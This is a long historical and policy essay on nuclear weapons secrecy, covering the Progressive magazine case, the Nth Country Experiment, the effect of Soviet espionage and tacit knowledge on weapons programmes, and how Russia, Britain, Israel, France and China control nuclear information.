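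Before ruling, Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel of weapons scientists, media representatives and a senior lawyer. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement, partly because it expected similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The offer failed, and on 26 March Warren issued a preliminary injunction to last until a full trial. *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes the injunction's terms, which covered any information in the article that the secretary of energy designated as Restricted Data. The secretary, whose department had complained, therefore decided what the magazine could not print.

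Newspapers had been cautious at first. On 11 March the *New York Times* called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price". Two weeks later it wrote that the government had failed to prove its case, and in May the board of the American Society of Newspaper Editors voted unanimously to join the appeal.

### The reports on the library shelves

In May 1979 Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the ACLU, found a 1956 progress report on nuclear weapons in the open section of the Los Alamos library. He had found another declassified weapons report there a year earlier. The General Accounting Office's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), a summary of the agency's investigation, describes one very sensitive report that, from July 1975 until May 1979, anyone could have read at the library or requested. The library kept no record of who had read or copied it.

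The magazine's lawyers asked Warren to lift the injunction because the government itself had made such information available. In June he refused, ruling that a mistaken declassification had not put the reports in the public domain. Part of the difficulty was that "public" could mean that anyone was able to read a report or that foreign weapons scientists probably had read it, and the magazine could prove only that anyone was able to read the reports. But the Act's definition of Restricted Data excludes anything "declassified", without specifying whether that includes information declassified by mistake.

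The discovery also undermined the claim that Morland's article was uniquely dangerous. According to GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979), an expert testified that releasing one highly sensitive document was the most serious security breach since the Second World War. GAO also thought the department had not tried to recover such a document quickly. An adversary who found it would have had an official source rather than Morland's informed guesses.

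By the time of the appeal, the government was arguing that the First Amendment did not protect technical information. The *Chicago Tribune* replied that public disputes increasingly depended on technical questions, and that giving technical information weaker protection should especially worry scientists.

### Charles Hansen's letter

In April the four Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that officials' public statements in the case were confirming Morland's account. Glenn's committee sent the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it in defiance of a government order. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, seven newspapers published it.

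Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had run a contest for hydrogen bomb designs drawn from public information, which an entrant would win if the department classified the design. In August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing what he had deduced without seeing Morland's article and asking why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. The department classified the letter and obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian* from printing it. The *Chicago Tribune* told officials that it would publish parts of the letter and dared them to stop it.

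On 16 September, days after the court of appeals heard the case, the *Madison Press Connection*, a small newspaper in the magazine's city, printed the letter. The government then dropped its case, saying that Hansen's letter had already revealed what it was trying to protect. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its cover story that November. The Justice Department investigated possible leaks by government scientists and announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone over the case.

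The letter gave the government a reason to drop the case without losing in court. DeVolpi and colleagues think officials were relieved, because the appeal was going badly and a defeat might have overturned the "born secret" reading of the Act. That seems likely, but the letter's author had also worked separately from Morland, which was good evidence that an injunction against one magazine could no longer protect much.

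### Why the ruling binds no other court

Warren's opinion would not have bound other courts even after a full trial, because federal trial judges are bound by the appeals court above them, not by one another. The opinion was also provisional, since a preliminary injunction requires only a reasonable likelihood that the party seeking it will win. Neither side questioned the other's experts before a judge, and Warren never made a final decision on whether the magazine would have broken the law.

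The appeal might have produced a binding answer, but the government's withdrawal made the case moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, dated 1 October 1979, is the single word "dismissed". Warren's opinion is precedent only in the loose sense that a later judge may find it persuasive, although Middle Tennessee State University describes it as continuing to provide precedent. The newspaper columnist Anthony Lewis worried about that kind of influence, writing in September 1979 that the six-month restraint was "a dangerous precedent", ready for other administrations and courts to use.

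### Did the lawsuit confirm the secret?

Before the government objected, Morland's readers could not tell whether his account was right. Even the Argonne scientists, who had training in physics, could say only that its general layout seemed reasonable. But to obtain an injunction, the government had to show that publication would cause harm, and an inaccurate article would have been much less harmful. Its lawyers could keep some evidence secret, but they also filed a public statement in which Jack Rosengren, a weapons expert, said that the article described the basic design concepts of American thermonuclear weapons. In his published findings, Warren called the article more accurate than anything yet in print. Later readers therefore knew that well-informed people had vouched for it.

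DeVolpi and colleagues argue that without this official verification, the article had essentially no value to another country. That is probably too strong, since a good idea can be worth testing even if nobody has confirmed it. But confirmation saves a weapons program from testing many wrong ideas. The Atomic Energy Commission's old policy of not commenting on outsiders' articles had avoided this problem, though it could not stop anyone from publishing.

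Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory who supported the magazine, debated the issue with Bethe in private letters between April and July 1979. Morland (2002) published the letters in *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence* after the government had declassified the secret ones. Kidder argued that a foreign government seriously interested in hydrogen bombs would gather competent physicists, who would search the literature on civilian fusion research, where the central idea had already appeared. He put the chance that they would miss the articles, or fail to understand them when read together, at "nil". He also sent Bethe a 1977 letter in which Livermore's classification officer warned the department that German scientists knew the idea and would probably discuss it openly within a few years.

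Bethe agreed that a country might set up such a group, but he doubted that every country's scientists would make the connection. He thought creative scientists seldom read semi-popular journals. He pointed to the French, who by his count had taken ten years to get from an atomic bomb to a thermonuclear test. Kidder replied that other technical or political problems might explain the delay. He also stressed that a hydrogen bomb would involve many tests and much political risk. Bethe accepted this but wanted to keep secrecy as a first line of defense for as long as possible.

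They also disagreed about the lawsuit. Bethe admitted that it had drawn attention to the hydrogen bomb even if the article never appeared, but he asked whether the government should let people publish any major secret for fear of publicity. Kidder thought it should not, provided the information really was secret. But he wrote that if the government was going to lose in court, it would have done better to allow publication without comment. He also complained that Rosengren's statement for the government exaggerated the article's accuracy, and that one of Morland's drawings was more likely to mislead a designer than to help one.

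In his last note to Kidder, Bethe agreed with him about two of the published articles but still disagreed about the French. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been public for years. It was a considerable concession from the government's most famous witness, but Bethe did not write that he had changed his mind about the injunction.

Nobody has publicly shown that any country used Morland's article to build a weapon. This does not establish that publication was safe, because a government that had used the article would have no reason to admit it. A country could also have learned the same things from Hansen's letter, the library reports or its own scientists, so it may have gained nothing from reading the article. Still, no public evidence since 1979 has supported the government's prediction that publication would cause direct and immediate damage.

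## How much design secrecy slows a weapons programme

The dispute over Morland's article raises the more general question of how much longer a country with competent physicists takes to get a weapon when it cannot see other countries' designs. There is better evidence on this question. Some physicists have tried to design bombs from public sources, the first five nuclear states tested both fission and thermonuclear weapons after starting with very different amounts of help, and the American laboratories have found out what happens when people who knew how to make something retire.

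### The Nth Country Experiment

Physicists began trying to reconstruct the bomb soon after Hiroshima. A group in Pennsylvania held seminars on it. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* explains that the group intentionally included no experts in the topics presented. Its members worked from prewar papers and the Smyth Report, which barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium.

The US government ran a more careful test in the 1960s. In 1960 France became the fourth country to explode a nuclear bomb, and American analysts started to worry about the next one, which they called the "Nth country". In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing secret could produce a "credible weapon design". The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records,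 has collected the surviving papers.

Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the project in 1966. They could use the laboratory's computers, but could read only unclassified material and get only unclassified technical help. Their supervising committee dealt with them only in writing, because the managers worried that a raised eyebrow would give something away. The laboratory gave them security clearances, since under the Atomic Energy Act any weapon design they thought of would be secret from the start.

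The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The physicists chose a plutonium weapon of the same general kind as the Nagasaki bomb. They believed they could have finished a uranium weapon much sooner, but they found plutonium a more interesting problem and expected it to be more useful to a country in the long run. They completed a first design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. The device would have fitted in an airplane or a truck but not on a missile.

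Outsiders have to judge from fragments whether the design would have worked, because reviewers have removed most of the technical findings from the published reports. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who wrote a critique of the design for Livermore, reported that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the physicists' numbers, and that confidence in the expected size of the explosion seemed "unwarranted". But Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the report, had told the physicists the bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

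Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concludes that the experiment is poor evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design. He found no sign in the report that anyone except the young physicists expected the design to perform as planned. He guesses that three new graduates lacked the range of experience to design such a weapon with much confidence, though three senior physicists with some engineering and chemistry might have managed it.

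The papers released since then weaken part of this. Frank opened the classified briefings on the project by noting that two facts about it were unclassified: the physicists had used only open sources, and they had succeeded. A State Department notice also called the design "workable", though a notice advertising a briefing is weak evidence. Frank and the critics may both have been right, because a bomb can explode with great force even if its yield is far from what its designers predicted.

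The physicists also had advantages that a small country's scientists might lack. Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They worked in a weapons laboratory and could use its library and computers. An appendix to their report mentions "possible security leak[s]" that they came across there and in published work, so they were not completely isolated from secret information. No second team did the same work with access to the secrets, so the experiment does not show how much longer the work took without them. But since three people working part-time got this far in three years, designing a first fission weapon without foreign help would probably delay a government with thirty good physicists by no more than about three years.

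### John Aristotle Phillips

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics student at Princeton, wrote a paper that outlined a crude plutonium bomb. He had read about Ted Taylor, a former weapon designer who argued that getting fissile material was the only real barrier to building such a bomb, and he wanted to prove Taylor right. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* quotes his reasoning that if an average or below-average student could design a workable bomb on paper, the government would see that it had to guard plutonium better. Freeman Dyson, the physicist who supervised the paper, told Phillips in advance that he would supply no classified information, and gave the finished paper an A.

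The press called Phillips the A-Bomb Kid. In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton alumni, Lange remembers months of argument on campus about whether the bomb would work. Lange writes that the public had finally figured out that no nuclear secrets were left.

Dyson later wrote that the sketch in Phillips's paper was far too rough for the question of whether it would explode to have any meaning. He got "the shivers" from how quickly a twenty-year-old had collected the information. The paper is therefore evidence of how easy the published material was to find, but it is weak evidence of how easily someone could turn that material into a weapon. It is also weak evidence about students in general, because Phillips became famous for producing something and nobody has counted the people who tried and gave up.

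Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified the paper, while others say that Dyson withdrew it himself and that no official ever seized it. In early 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips went to the FBI. But producing fissile material was a larger problem for Pakistan than obtaining a design, and it solved that problem with centrifuge technology that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

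### Five timetables

Paper designs leave out nearly everything else a real programme has to do. The test dates of the first five nuclear states reflect all of that work, so they are more realistic evidence but harder to interpret.

| Country | Serious effort began (approximate) | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Time between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
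| Soviet Union | 1945 | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | 1947 | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| France | 1954 | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | 1955 | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

The starting years are debatable, since every government did some research before it committed to a weapons programme. The thermonuclear column leaves out tests in which fusion supplied only a small part of the energy, such as a Soviet test in August 1953. It also leaves out a British attempt in May 1957 that fell well short of its target.

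The United States built its first bomb faster than any later country, although it started with the least knowledge. Every later programme knew that a bomb was possible and could read the Smyth Report. If missing information had been the main obstacle, those programmes should have been faster. The Americans had more money, more industry and the urgency of war, and these evidently mattered more than the information available to later programmes.

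As the last column shows, China needed less than three years to get from a fission weapon to a thermonuclear one, while France needed more than eight. Officials guarded thermonuclear design as closely as anything in the field, and both countries worked without official access to it. Secrecy may have slowed both of them, but it cannot explain why France took three times as long as China. Bethe's argument from the French delay, made in his 1979 letters to Kidder, is therefore weak.

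### What the spies saved

The Soviet Union is the best case for studying the value of design information because it obtained so much. Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow what Shapin calls a wealth of information on the design of the bomb. When the British arrested him in 1950, David Lilienthal was shocked that the spy had been so central to the project. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist at Los Alamos, separately passed on design information, so Soviet officials could check one source against the other.

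*Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of reading notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, gives two figures for the amount of intelligence material the Soviets collected. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet program, mentioned a new batch of about 3,000 pages, in addition to a large collection he had already reviewed. A physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes, mostly classified American reports.

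The Soviet designers followed the American plutonium bomb closely for their first test, but they could not simply build from the plans. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues quote the historian Michael Gordin, who points out that ordinary materials such as epoxies, washers and solder differed between the two countries. Soviet engineers had to measure the properties of their own materials, even in the few cases where they had the full American details. Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief who ran the program, also suspected that the stolen papers might be a trap, so he had scientists check the results, often without telling them where the figures came from.

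Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme one or two years. David Holloway thought that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. They tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951, but by then they had learned from the 1949 test, which had drawn on intelligence, so the 1951 date doesn't show exactly how long they would have taken alone.

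The design information alone may have saved less than that. The first large Soviet reactor for making plutonium started up in June 1948, and the program did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until the middle of 1949. Even if the design had been finished in 1946, the bomb could not have been built before then. According to Shapin, Fuchs seems to have known little about plutonium production. The spies' reports probably helped most earlier, by showing Soviet planners which ways of making the material the Americans had found worth funding.

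Fuchs's information helped the Soviets even less with the hydrogen bomb. He left Los Alamos in 1946, five years before the Americans found a workable design, so he knew only a fusion approach that they later dropped. Most historians believe that Soviet physicists found the working idea for themselves in about 1954. Some Americans have suspected that the Soviets learned it by analyzing fallout from the 1952 American test, but Soviet participants said their attempt to collect samples had failed.

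Britain is a useful comparison because it had much of the design knowledge legitimately. About twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos. One of them, William Penney, led the British bomb project, and Fuchs advised it. The Americans cut off cooperation in 1946, but these men still remembered what they had learned. Even so, Britain needed almost six years to build a bomb. Its reactors delivered their first plutonium in 1952, and Britain tested the bomb that October.

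A hint seems to have helped France build a thermonuclear weapon. According to Pierre Billaud, a physicist in the French programme, his colleague Michel Carayol had written down the right idea in the spring of 1967, but the others had not seen its importance. That autumn a senior British weapons scientist let the French know, through a military attaché, which of their ideas was correct. They tested the weapon less than a year later. If Billaud is right, the French already had the idea and only needed someone who knew to confirm it. Livermore's managers had insisted on written messages to prevent this kind of help.

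China had Soviet advisers and equipment until the two governments fell out around 1960. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who both worked in the American weapons laboratories, claim that Fuchs also briefed a Chinese physicist in 1959, after his release from prison. Nobody has confirmed the briefing. Chinese accounts credit the hydrogen bomb to a group of China's own theorists, and no clear evidence of a foreign hint has appeared.

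### Tacit knowledge and "uninvention"

The Soviet engineers had the plans and still had much to work out for themselves, which suggests that plans leave out something important. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that weapon design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Drawing on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on designers' recollections, they conclude that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, be uninvented. A country that wanted them back would have to reinvent part of the work, because copying old documents would not be enough. They suggest that even a ban on testing would gradually erode the skill.

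Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos. In an article for The Independent, they write that the wartime physicists expected making the plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

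Frank, the Livermore designer, held a similar view. At a briefing where he presented the Nth Country project, in which three beginners had worked from a library, he recalled the popular postwar belief that a few sheets of paper could carry the secret of the bomb to another country. He granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

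The laboratories' experience since the United States stopped testing in 1992 also fits the argument. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) found that designers worried about replacing even one glue in an old warhead. They were unsure that the warhead would still work, even though they had test data from earlier decades.

The argument is stronger on the importance of skill than on uninvention. The later programs were slow, which fits the argument, but they were also short of money and industry, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from a shortage of skill. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, lists what a country needs besides the will to build a bomb, including fissile material, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. A country missing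 any of these will be slow however skilled its designers are.

The Nth Country experiment also counts against the argument, because its physicists had no experienced designers to learn from and still produced a design that at least one veteran thought would explode. They did not have to build it, so they never needed a machinist's or a metallurgist's skill. But the result suggests that a disarmed country that kept its physicists and libraries could recover a crude design fairly soon. Compact modern warheads would take much longer. Gusterson also describes laboratories working hard to pass on their skill without tests, through simulations, small experiments and old test records, so a government willing to pay can slow the loss.

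Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, uses the idea more cautiously. He treats a weapons programme as a large system of materials, skills and institutions, and the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling it.

If weapons skill lies in people, governments should also watch who hires them. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where new nuclear states would find skilled workers if they were not recruiting unemployed Soviet weapon scientists. Rules about documents do little to stop a country from training its own workers.

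### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American warheads. Officials have not said what it is made of. A plant at Oak Ridge last made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The work required more Fogbank, but nobody could make it any more. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

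Los Alamos published more details in its weapons journal that year. Engineers rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from the records they had, but some of the material they made was faulty. They eventually found that the material needed an impurity, which the old process had left in and modern cleaning methods removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known the impurity was needed.

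The original Fogbank workers succeeded by repeating a procedure that they could not fully explain, and nobody knew about the impurity it depended on. Much tacit knowledge of the process did disappear when they retired, and writers often cite Fogbank as an example of such loss. But calling the workers back might not have solved the problem, because they had never known about the impurity. A rival with a stolen manual and cleaner ingredients would have failed in the same way.

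The Americans solved the Fogbank problem with archives, old samples and plenty of money. The case is good evidence that documents alone will not reproduce an advanced warhead, but it has little bearing on crude ones, because a country building its first bomb would not need Fogbank.

### Material or design

The early weapons programmes had to wait for fissile material. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed. The Soviet Union and Britain tested their first bombs within months of receiving enough plutonium. China exploded its first bomb nine months after its enrichment plant first produced weapon-grade uranium.

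The Nth Country report estimated that a plant supplying plutonium for five to ten weapons a year would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, in 1960s prices, and would employ several hundred people. In a single year, the plant would have used roughly a hundred times as much labor as the whole design, which took three person-years.

The main reason for thinking that design secrecy matters little against governments is that they can work on a design while they wait for fissile material. In Shapin's summary, Wellerstein holds that diplomacy, treaties and export controls on hard-to-make components have all mattered more than sensitive information. Wellerstein has also said that without any of the secrecy the world "would not measurably become more dangerous".

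Wellerstein's claim goes too far if it includes information on how to make fissile material. Bomb designs are unimportant because the material is hard to make, and a country that obtains a centrifuge design is past that obstacle. His claim is stronger for the basic design of a fission weapon.

Scarce material can also be a reason to keep better designs secret. If a plant produces enough plutonium for two crude weapons a year, a design that needs half as much lets the country build four without another reactor. Better designs are also smaller. The Nth Country bomb was too big for a missile, and a country that can deliver its weapons only by airplane is less of a threat to distant enemies.

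A short secret comes closest to being decisive for fusion weapons. Shapin quotes Wellerstein's remark that the central idea "could be given away on the back of a napkin". *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) describes how the physicist John Wheeler lost a classified document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington in January 1953. Investigators took the sleeping car apart but never found the document, and President Eisenhower was furious. A foreign agent who picked it up would still have had to decide whether it was genuine. But the French case suggests how much a programme can gain from being told that it has the right idea. The Nth Country physicists thought their fission bomb was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one. The secret is therefore worth more to a country that cannot test. Even so, China's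 timetable shows that secrecy may not delay a determined government for long.

A small group with stolen material would not have the years of producing material in which a government's physicists can work on the design, and it would probably have no first-rate physicists. Phronesisaical (2012), a blog that discusses nuclear policy, doubts the common claim that all the information is already public, and argues that secrecy keeps usable information from terrorists and "semi-competent amateurs". Selden, however, thought a terrorist group could succeed if it was technically very capable and had a lot of resources.

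Taylor argued that terrorists might be content with a far smaller explosion than any army would want. Wellerstein replies that the Nth Country Experiment is therefore weak evidence about them, since its physicists were aiming at something harder. The political scientist John Mueller, cited in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), says that al-Qaeda allegedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons. If that is right, al-Qaeda never got far enough for a missing design to matter. No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough fissile material for a bomb, so nobody has seen how much design secrecy would hinder a group that had.

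## How other states control nuclear information

The United States starts with a legal definition of what is secret. Most other nuclear states focus on controlling the people who know the secrets, an approach the Soviet Union took furthest. These states decide who joins the program, where those people live and whom they may talk to, and largely let officials decide what counts as secret.

### Cities that were not on the map

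From 1946 the Soviet government built its main weapons laboratories and fissile material plants in ten closed cities, which it left off public maps. Each took the name of another town plus a number, so Sarov, the site of the first weapons laboratory, became Arzamas-16. Officials classified the history of Sarov's monastery because it would have given away the location. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes a double fence around 232 square kilometers at Sarov, with more fences around the technical areas inside. In a zone outside the perimeter, every resident needed a permit, and outsiders could not stay the night or pick mushrooms.

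People who moved to a closed city signed an agreement not to reveal anything that could help locate it, including the names of nearby rivers. Security officers read their mail. At first residents could leave only on business, with rare exceptions for illness or a family emergency. By 1954 managers could let selected workers leave on vacation, but they paid those who stayed a bonus of half a month's salary.

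Prisoners did much of the construction. The secret police avoided using anyone with less than three years left to serve, and sent the prisoners to remote camps afterward. Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the cities took their physical isolation and evasive language from the Gulag, the Soviet system of labor camps.

Compartmentalization was stricter than in the Manhattan Project. Each site had its own codenames for nuclear materials and changed them from time to time, so uranium might be called "lead", "tar" or "phosphorus". Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran a plutonium workshop, recalled that his staff did not know how much plutonium was in the boxes they sent to the next plant. He also said that the secrecy often threatened workers' safety.

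Soviet secrecy hid the work inside the buildings better than it hid the buildings themselves. By 1965 American intelligence had identified every Soviet center that produced fissile material, largely from overhead photographs. But in 1964 its analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be enriching much uranium with centrifuges, even though a full industrial centrifuge plant was already running there.

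The Soviet Union was less successful at keeping the centrifuge technology itself at home. It had used German and Austrian specialists after the war, kept them away from weapons work, and made them wait two years before going home. One of them, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, still remembered how the machine worked after the wait and patented a centrifuge in the West. Bukharin quotes the chief Soviet centrifuge designer, who called this plagiarism and said that managers kept quiet because a protest would have revealed their own program. The designer's account is partisan, since Zippe and his German colleagues had done much of the early development.

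### Permission to publish

Most Soviet scientists worked outside the closed cities, where security offices called First Departments monitored them. These offices still exist at all Russian universities and research institutes, and The Moscow Times (2015) describes them as closely associated with the FSB, the Russian security service. At a meeting in October 2015, biologists at Moscow State University learned that they should ask their First Department for permission to publish, "despite the obvious absurdity of the whole situation".

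The university has since gone further. T-invariant's *Don’t leave room 663* (2025) describes a directive that requires staff to get a formal expert review before any open publication, which includes seminar talks, dissertation defenses and even peer reviews for journals.

A system like this might have stopped the Berkeley paper on neptunium in 1940, but it delays everyone, including people whose work has no possible military use. The penalties for getting it wrong are also severe. The Moscow Times reports that in 2012 a court sentenced two professors to 12 and 12½ years in prison, although the chairman of their department said nothing in their research justified their arrest.

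Britain has no general requirement of this kind. It relies mainly on the Official Secrets Acts, which punish leaks and spying on many subjects besides nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs received the maximum sentence of 14 years under the 1911 Act. The 1989 Act covers officials and contractors who disclose defence information without permission, and prosecutors normally have to show that the disclosure did damage. Journalists who receive a leaked secret can also commit an offence by publishing it, if they have reason to believe this would do damage. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older spying offences.

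Britain also has a voluntary system for the press, dating from 1912. A committee of officials and editors issues standing notices on subjects that editors should ask about before publishing, and one covers nuclear weapons. Editors face no penalty for ignoring a notice, but the Official Secrets Acts still apply.

The notices helped keep details of the British bomb out of the press. Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a few ministers decided to build it in January 1947 without telling the full cabinet. In May 1948 the defence minister told Parliament, in a single answer, that Britain was developing atomic weapons, and officials used a notice to ask editors not to report details. Such requests work when a few editors control most of what people read and generally trust the officials. They would have been little use against someone like Charles Hansen, the American hobbyist who mailed out his own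 account of the hydrogen bomb.

### Israel's unacknowledged weapons

Israel's nuclear secrecy mainly protects a political policy of not officially confirming that it has nuclear weapons, though foreign governments and experts widely believe that it does. Since the 1960s, its governments have said that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. A military censor, whose powers go back to British emergency regulations of 1945, reviews what Israeli media publish on the subject. Journalists usually get around this by attributing claims about the weapons to "foreign reports". The historian Avner Cohen, whose work the censor had blocked, published his history of the program in the United States in 1998.

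Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked for years as a technician at the nuclear center near Dimona, secretly took photographs inside it and gave them to the *Sunday Times* in London in 1986. The newspaper asked outside experts to examine his account, including the former American weapon designer Ted Taylor, and published the story on 5 October. By then Israeli agents had lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and taken him to Israel by ship. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004 the government barred him from leaving the country or talking to foreigners without permission.

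The Israeli government made Vanunu's story more believable by abducting him, just as American officials had made Howard Morland's article more believable by suing. But Israel's policy of ambiguity survived because it never depended on foreigners being ignorant. The policy relieves neighboring governments of some of the pressure to respond with their own weapons, and helps the United States avoid an open quarrel with an ally. American officials help maintain it through a 2012 classification bulletin that restricts what federal employees may say about a possible Israeli nuclear capability.

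### Archives that opened and closed again

Russian officials began to release the history of the Soviet program in the early 1990s, partly because the people who had built the bomb wanted credit. *Dividing the glory of the fathers*, a 1993 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, covers a quarrel between nuclear scientists and the intelligence service over whose work mattered more, and includes new information from an intelligence colonel. In February 1995, President Yeltsin ordered the publication of archive papers up to 1954 (*Yeltsin Orders Publication of Atomic Bomb Papers*, Los Angeles Times, 1995). The Russian Academy of Sciences published ten volumes of documents between 1998 and 2009, according to Siddiqi.

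Russian openness about the Soviet bomb program was selective. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, describes a conference in May 1996 at which participants in the program and Russian historians presented more than 100 papers. He thought the Russian weapon scientist German Goncharov had written the most detailed account yet of the first Soviet thermonuclear weapons. But Goncharov drew largely on the Presidential Archive, which was closed to foreign scholars, so they could not check his reading of the documents.

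Russian weapon scientists wrote another history for the American government under contract, covering 715 Soviet tests in 2,000 pages. Both countries were still keeping the work secret when the Los Angeles Times published *U.S. Paid Russian Scientists to Write Soviet Arms History*.

Russia's 1993 law on state secrets normally limits secrecy to 30 years, but material on the Soviet nuclear program can stay secret for 50, according to the historian Nikita Petrov, quoted in The Moscow Times (2009). Even the 30-year limit gives historians little help with Soviet papers, because Russian courts applied it only to documents written after the law passed (Savranskaya, 2013). In 2014 an interdepartmental commission extended the secrecy of Soviet secret police files by another 30 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Information on Soviet Secret Police to Remain Classified*. The secret police had helped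 to run the early nuclear program, though the commission's decision was not about nuclear weapons.

Officials still release documents when it suits them. In 2019 the state nuclear company Rosatom published a series of formerly classified papers, including a May 1945 order to move German equipment to a Soviet laboratory, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. TASS, the state news agency, says such releases have accelerated. Historians therefore get more documents but have no effective right to request particular ones.

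Britain has withdrawn nuclear files that were already open to the public. The Ministry of Defence asked the National Archives to withdraw a series of nuclear weapons records in July 2018 and one on atomic energy that November, according to The National Archives' *Records of the AB and ES series placed access under review*. Researchers found out when they could no longer order the files. The South China Morning Post's *Access denied* reported that the withdrawn papers dated from 1939 to the 1980s and included more than 1,700 files on Britain's first bombs. It named the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority as the body responsible. The two accounts are compatible, because a minister's answer in CND's *Deidre Brock MP raises questions on Britain’s nuclear weapons archive files* describes a joint security review by the authority, the ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment. Departments are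 allowed to recall their old files without giving the archive a reason.

Reviewers first returned series that were unlikely to contain anything sensitive, then sorted the rest by original classification and date, and then began reading the remaining files in depth. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of nuclear archive records* (2025) reports that by October 2025, seven years after the withdrawal, more than 70,000 files were open again and about 3,800 of the last 9,000 were still pending. If those are the only files still closed, the ministry has cleared about 95 percent of what it withdrew for release. The American search of the 1990s and 2000s also closed records to historians for years and found few secrets. Britain closed both series entirely before checking which parts needed to be closed, and the ministry has treated freedom of information requests for the files as too burdensome to answer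 during the review.

Veterans of British nuclear tests have long sought information about their radiation exposure. In April 2026 a defence minister said that a transfer from a separate database had made more than 19,300 historic testing records public, according to Parallel Parliament's *Veterans* (2026).

A 2008 French law indefinitely closes public archives that could help someone design, make, use or locate nuclear weapons. When President Macron promised in July 2021 to open the archives on French tests in Polynesia, he kept that exception. Like Restricted Data, the French rule is defined by subject and has no expiry date, but it applies only to public archives.

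China has released much less, and usually only once a secret is no longer useful. In 1987 the government decided to close the base in Qinghai province where scientists had developed China's first nuclear bombs, and state media announced the closure in 1995. The base is now a museum. Yu Min, one of the main designers of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, worked in anonymity until the late 1980s.

### Sharing secrets with an ally

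British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project under a secret agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill made at Quebec in 1943. Most members of Congress had never heard of it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended the exchange of weapons information with every other country. Britain lost access to a project it had helped to start. Britain's arrest of Fuchs in early 1950 wrecked talks that were under way on restoring cooperation.

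In 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a thermonuclear weapon, Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the president share weapon design information with allies, but only those that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. This condition keeps the exchange from creating a new nuclear state. An ally qualifies only after it has done the hardest work itself, which in 1958 limited the exchange to Britain.

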